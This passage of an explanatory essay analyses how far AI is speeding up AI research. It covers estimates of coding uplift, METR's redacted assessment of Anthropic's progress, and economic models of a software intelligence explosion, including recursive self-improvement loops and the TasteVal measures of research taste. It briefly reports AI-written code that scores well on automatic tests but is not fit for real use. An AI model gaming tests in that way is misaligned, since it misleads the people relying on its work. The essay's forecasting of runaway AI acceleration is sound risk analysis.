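The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so merging eight times as much code requires an enormous speedup per hour, and they gain mainly from the hours they save. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day and need only a modest speedup per hour to produce the same amount. The effects cancel because the increase happens to be about eightfold, and Kwa shows that the cancellation is almost exact when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about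 7.4.

The calculation is less certain than it looks in the table because it treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If AI inflates the amount of code by a factor of 1.83, from the middle of that range, Anthropic's true increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about two.

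Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. He has seen little sign that the newer models are much wordier than their predecessors.

Kwa is more troubled by code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. At METR, he has seen people build a web interface for watching long AI runs, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Coding with AI can also be fun, which can lead people to do too much of it. A reader of Kwa's note described a team that could now test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

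Kwa's colleagues disagree about how much to rely on the calculation. Nate Rush, who also thinks a twofold uplift is plausible, objected to updating so much on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has almost no value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate of the uplift from coding tools alone. The uplift would be higher if AI also helps with the rest of a researcher's work. Making that work just 1.3 times as productive would raise the Cobb-Douglas estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

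None of this contradicts Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa did not find this reassuring, because Anthropic's measure leaves out growth in compute. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but Anthropic would attribute only a twofold speedup to AI.

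### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's assessment started from the progress of the models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR held about fifteen interviews and saw an unusual range of Anthropic's internal records. According to Mowshowitz, these included test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance.

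METR did not expect to find a large speedup. Research usually has diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in compute, so METR thought a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

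METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In about a year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The interval leaves out some of the most important uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or how the index handles task difficulty. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's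 earlier models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR therefore gave a looser overall judgement, which also drew on interviews and evidence it could not publish. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

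### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR had Anthropic's own figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the steeper rise in scores. Buying more chips is the most obvious way for a company to speed up, but training compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier rate of progress already reflects that growth. Compute could explain the steeper rise only if it had started growing faster than before.

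The remaining possible explanations are hiring, better ideas, new training methods and AI assistance. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

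With Greenblatt's exponents, a multiplier of 1.8 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.9, close to the 2.8 that Kwa derived from code. The two estimates start from different data, so the match is encouraging, but it is partly luck because Kwa's figure is for the spring, before Anthropic had the models that its staff rated most highly in October. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

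The speedup still comes mostly from people working with AI. Staff told METR that AI working fully on its own was not yet the main source, though there were signs that it would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next twelve months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, so it saw a significant risk that better models would speed up progress further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

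### Did Anthropic speed up, or catch up?

The figure of 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025 to its rate before then, so an unusually slow earlier period would inflate it. Scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year and it had gone through a slow period, the same recent progress would be a speedup of only 1.45. METR listed among its caveats that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

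The blogger nostalgebraist offers one possible reason for Anthropic's slow start in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. On the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks similar on the graph. If reasoning models had caused one doubling and AI assistance another, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as in early 2024, but each company has sped up only once. On this view, Anthropic was late to train its models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

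A new training method can have an effect this large. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for signs of acceleration. On three, the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the change.

This is a strong objection to attributing the whole factor of 1.9 to AI, but a weaker one to METR's conclusion, because METR also thinks that other causes were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about the months since then. A new training method should raise the rate of progress once, as seems to have happened at OpenAI after 2024, while AI assistance should keep raising it as the assistants improve. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had increased again recently, which favours AI assistance as the explanation, but this evidence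 covers a short period and few models.

The break in the trend may also be partly a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways, including with only public models. A sudden improvement when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. dprkay thinks two of the unreleased models are versions of models that Anthropic did release, so they add less independent evidence than two separate models would. METR's newer data count against a jump with no later acceleration, which would have been a reasonable interpretation of the public models alone.

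### Do faster scores mean faster research?

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. AI research includes many such tasks, such as making a program run faster or training a model to a lower loss, but it also involves deciding what to try next, which no benchmark in the index measures well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests of public models two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. They too treat limited judgement as a weakness of current models, and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

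High scores can also overstate how useful a model is at work. In August 2025 METR reported that AI systems often wrote code that scored well on automatic tests but was not ready for real use, because of gaps in testing and problems with formatting and quality.

AI can perform worse on real work than on tests and still improve equally fast on both. If the real tasks it could handle were always a tenth as long as the test tasks it could handle, both lengths would grow at the same rate, and if that rate doubled on tests, it would also double on real work. Test scores would exaggerate the speedup if the gap between the two had started to widen faster, for example because Anthropic trained its models more heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

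METR notes that its estimate of the speedup may be too high, either because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check or because METR gave too little weight to hiring and other ordinary causes. The estimate may be too low if automating further research tasks speeds up progress again. METR also saw evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

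### The evidence outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered. Its full report, about 100 pages long, included a detailed list of the data it saw and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Both are missing from the public version, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding that nothing is likely to stop progress within a year.

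METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine evidence that often had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion is still somewhat credible because METR depends on donations rather than fees from AI companies, and because it had expected to find less acceleration than it did.

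Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions, which was that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. His argument is reasonable, but it means that the evidence most useful to forecasters is the least likely to become public.

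Anthropic's earlier public risk report gave outsiders less information about the speedup than the private version did. In the public report, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

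Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign, so it matters whether the speedup is just under or just over a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

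McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish, "in the coming weeks", its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stands against that policy. That analysis could resolve the dispute over causes only if it separated the effects of hiring, new training methods and AI assistance, which would require much of the information that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

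## Does more research effort bring proportionally faster progress?

Anthropic's staff report a much larger speedup in their own work than METR found in the company's overall progress. Both could be right, because a large speedup on part of a job can have a small effect on the whole.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 60 of those hours' work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 hours, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 40 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share. The earlier formula for a researcher who spends half their time coding is the same law.

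The limit rises as AI takes over more kinds of work, from 2.5 when AI does 60% of the work to 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the same effect in terms of researchers' time. Once AI can do 95% of the tasks, people can all move to the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort. Extending AI to one more kind of task can therefore matter more than making it faster at the tasks it already does.

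Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, but the work required for research can grow, because each discovery can make the next one harder to find.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists model this with an idea production function. A simple version for AI is

growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *L* is research effort, such as the number of equally good researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress straight away. (It has nothing to do with the λ used earlier for the rate at which breakthroughs arrive.) If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then every time efficiency doubles,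 the same researchers improve it only half as fast as before.

With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.6 times as fast at first. By the time efficiency has grown by about 62%, progress is back to its old speed. A company that wants steady progress has to keep adding researchers, and in the long run

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *L*

The ratio λ/β, usually called *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

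AI could break this pattern by supplying the effort itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and a better algorithm halves the cost of running it. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort now grows in proportion to *A*, and putting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. In this model, full automation is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

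### How strong is the feedback?

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a single AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take three papers and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI copies grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling, so progress speeds up. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no new hardware.

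Estimates of *r* for real research come from comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The best data came from image recognition, where Epoch AI counted the people publishing papers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

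Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures. They thought *r* could be up to twice as high because the data left out improvements made after the main training run, and up to twice as high again because the data also left out new capabilities. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered this to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for their experiments. They estimated a 30 to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions.

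The adjustments affect the result at least as much as the data do. Halving the image-recognition estimate to account for fixed hardware, without first raising it, gives 0.7, which implies that progress would fizzle. The upward adjustments are reasonable guesses, but few measurements support their size.

Software could improve quickly even if its progress were slowing. If software first doubled in a month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, yet software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. With *r* = 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days. Long training runs would slow progress, but they might get shorter too. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

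More recent estimates support the same conclusion. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Their central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Each doubling of efficiency would multiply the speed of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months.

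A λ of 1.4 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Historical data usually determine the ratio of the two exponents better than either exponent alone. Halving both exponents leaves *r* unchanged, but the tenfold speedup then takes about 32 months instead of 17. So even a precise estimate of *r* would leave a lot of uncertainty about dates.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the estimates of *r*. The estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from growing compute, which would make the estimates too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

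### When experiments need chips

So far research effort has meant labour alone, but researchers also need compute for experiments. The usual way to combine the two is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, of the kind Thomas Kwa used for code and other work. If labour and experiment compute start out equally important,

research input = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

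where *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour, and both start at 1. At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

research input = 1 / (½/*K* + ½/*L*)

With *K* fixed at 1, ten times as much labour raises research input 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. This is the same result as Amdahl's law gives when AI speeds up half the work. The ceiling rises steeply as labour becomes a better substitute for compute:

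| σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case like the fourth row, where unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. A ceiling that high would allow enormous acceleration before compute stopped it. Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of research assumes σ is exactly 1, so it has no ceiling.

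The results for a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 1 differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 16 with a thousand times the labour. Research labour at AI companies has grown only modestly so far, so forecasters can infer little from the current speedup about how high the ceiling is.

Researchers with plenty of labour and little compute would also change how they work. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could check each experiment for bugs before running it, stop it once the answer was clear, and focus on methods that need little compute. They could also extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

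Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Efficiency gains then multiply both inputs, so research input doubles whenever *A* doubles, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. But this holds only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay informative. If researchers always have to test ideas on models close to the best current one, their test models must advance as algorithms improve, and the same chips can run no more experiments than before.

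### One history, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace people, companies should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. In the model,

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

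so σ is the slope of a line through the data. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies would buy about three times as much of it per employee at σ = 0.5, and a hundred times as much at σ = 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated a slope, σ, of 2.58, which would make labour and compute very good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as a company's research compute divided by the compute it used for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

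Both answers come from the same history, but they depend on how the research input is measured. Compute became far cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee. If the input is raw compute, companies seem to have substituted it for labor as its price fell. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages did. If the input is experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on them even as they became more expensive, which makes sense if researchers could not do without them.

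Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first. But taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input.

The second version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure, is therefore constant in their data. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but there is no good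 evidence that it did.

The analysis also uses only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

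If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, progress speeds up only when λ multiplied by labour's share exceeds β. With equal shares and the exponents that Chan and colleagues used, the product is 0.70 and β is 1.01, so progress slows down. An *r* of 1.4 looks well above the threshold only if compute for experiments is not a constraint.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

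*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, tries to avoid settling what σ is. It asks how strongly research currently responds to better AI. The question is whether progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

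Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through these steps, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

The return to research is again the ratio *r*, but effort now includes compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. With these two values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

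To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

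Even 9% is probably too high, because labour is only one part of research effort. Greenblatt's formula gives a figure closer to 5% a point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all software improvements are counted. With the tenfold figure, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% would exceed it. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year.

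In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful for research, but also that research inputs are now growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of research effort to keep rising as models improve, so an average over 2025 and early 2026 may understate the current value.

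All of this is consistent with METR's finding that AI has helped Anthropic progress about twice as fast. AI can greatly speed up research while the company still needs more chips and people to keep accelerating.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose the cost of training depends on two processes and AI is good at improving only one. Once that process costs almost nothing, improving it further has little effect on the total cost. Some improvements also have a limit. If the code that runs a model's calculations uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. The paper calls such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

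METR saw something similar on a small scale when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

### Can many weak researchers replace a brilliant one?

Most of these models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace an exceptional one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

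Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

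Tadepalli calculated one return for AI's efficiency on fixed tasks and another for its capability, each of which has to exceed 1. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The return for capability was 3.45. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. The growth of efficiency alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

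Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out limits on experiment compute, which could prevent acceleration even if both conditions hold. Its capability figure also depends on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Converting a large program to another language and inventing the transformer might each take experts several months, but an AI that can do the first may be far from able to do the second.

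### Do these equations apply to breakthroughs?

The equations describe smooth progress, and forecasters mostly fit them to periods in which efficiency rose steadily. One argument for applying them to breakthroughs is that the data already include some. For example, an estimate of *r* for language models that covers the switch from LSTMs to transformers averages over large and small ideas. If a field finds ideas of every size roughly at random, more research should produce more large ones too.

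Refinements might also lead to a breakthrough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that an AI built only to score well on benchmarks discovers an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating its weights while people use it. That would supply the continual learning that many researchers consider missing.

The case against assuming that progress speeds up in proportion to effort starts from how few breakthroughs there have been. The transformer was invented only once, so nobody knows whether twice as many researchers in 2012 would have found it two years earlier or at about the same time. A curve fitted to that period can include the gain from the transformer without showing how its timing depended on research effort.

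AI may also add much more effort to some kinds of research than to others. It can test thousands of small changes against a clear score, but a fundamentally new method may do worse than the old one until someone has developed it for months. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up measurable improvements but help less with major breakthroughs. Chan and colleagues add that some problems have to be solved in sequence, which limits how much even a huge workforce can do at once.

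Suppose, for example, that one idea is missing, ideas of that size arrive every five years on average, and AI increases the effort going into small improvements a hundredfold. If AI also increases the effort going into the search for the missing idea a hundredfold, and the rate of breakthroughs is proportional to the square root of effort, the median wait falls from 3.5 years to about four months. If AI contributes nothing to that search, the median wait stays at 3.5 years, and the small improvements may run out in the meantime. Both cases are compatible with an *r* of 1.4 estimated from past data.

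The arguments for a smooth model are strongest if transformative AI needs only more of the kind of progress seen since 2019, because forecasters have years of data on that. If it needs another idea as important as the transformer, forecasters have to estimate separately how AI labour affects the rate of breakthroughs. None of these papers includes such an estimate. The effect probably depends on AI's research taste, which most of the equations represent only as more effort.

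## Can AI find the missing ideas itself?

AI can speed up research by carrying out people's ideas faster or by coming up with better ones. Suppose a company has a list of 50 possible learning methods and can test ten a year. If one of them works and the company tests them in random order, the average wait is about two and a half years. With AI doing the programming, the company might test all 50 in a year, which would cut the average wait to six months. But if none of the 50 works, the company finds that out four years sooner and still needs a new idea.

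Faster testing can still help in that case, because failed experiments can lead to new ideas and researchers who no longer write code have more time to think. These effects are indirect and hard to predict. AI directly shortens the wait for a breakthrough only if it adds the right idea to the list or picks it out early.

### Designing better experiments

Until 2026, forecasters had to rely on expert guesses about how fast AI's research taste was improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tasks are secret so that no model can have seen a solution.

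To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI agents. The model they are testing acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and reads reports on the results but cannot run code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs. The Researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and five days to use them. It can see its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set it never sees.

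Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They worked with the same Coder and the same budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach the same score

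Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If the expert finished after 40 hours with a score the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Having a Researcher with a multiplier of 2 is like having a chip that runs experiments twice as fast.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | The expert matches the model's 40 hours in about one |
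| o1 | 0.07 | The expert matches the model's 40 hours in about three |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | The expert matches the model's 40 hours in about 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | The model matches the expert's 40 hours in about 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | The model matches the expert's 40 hours in about 17 |

Opus 5.5 is probably better than the experts at these tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for its multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across their 20 models than in any single figure. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months from 2023 until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has since doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0.

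Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results. They measured how far each run had improved on a deliberately weak solution by the end of its 40 hours, relative to the expert's improvement. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant break in the trend. The two measures can diverge because scores usually rise quickly and then flatten. Suppose an expert's score is 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model whose scores are 11% higher throughout reaches 100 in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2 even though its final result is only 11% better. A breakthrough matters mainly because it takes a field further than the old methods could, so the slower trend in final quality is a better guide to whether AI can find the missing ideas.

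The models still have some basic weaknesses. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance. Its multiplier rose 1.38-fold for 53% more money, although the confidence interval includes the possibility of no gain.

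### Could better taste sustain the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues found that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15%. They estimated the actual increase at 9%, but left research taste for later work. TasteVal measures part of research taste. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes experiments about 15% more productive, almost exactly the increase required.

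The other part of research effort, the work of the AI researchers themselves, depends on the return to researcher quality, γ. This measures how much more research AI does with the same computing as it becomes more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that progress would sustain itself if γ were above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above that threshold.

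This calculation assumes a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only when γ is in the upper half of that range, and it can't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research, where experiments can occupy thousands of chips, as it does on one chip with quick and reliable scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation, and it is weak evidence about a company that still relies on people to choose its experiments.

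### Did any model invent anything?

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature and sort them into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjust a known recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts in a new way, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones have a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful tenth of runs.

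The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to develop a new method, or the tasks may not reward one.

The best runs did contain more new combinations and modifications than the weaker ones, and models before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produced modifications. If Sholto Douglas is right that the ingredients of the transformer were available two years before anyone put them together, this increase may matter more than the lack of submissions in the fourth class. But the classes describe only how a submission relates to earlier work. Most new combinations of known parts are unimportant, and a model that produces many of them may still never produce one as important as the transformer.

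### Choosing between ideas before testing them

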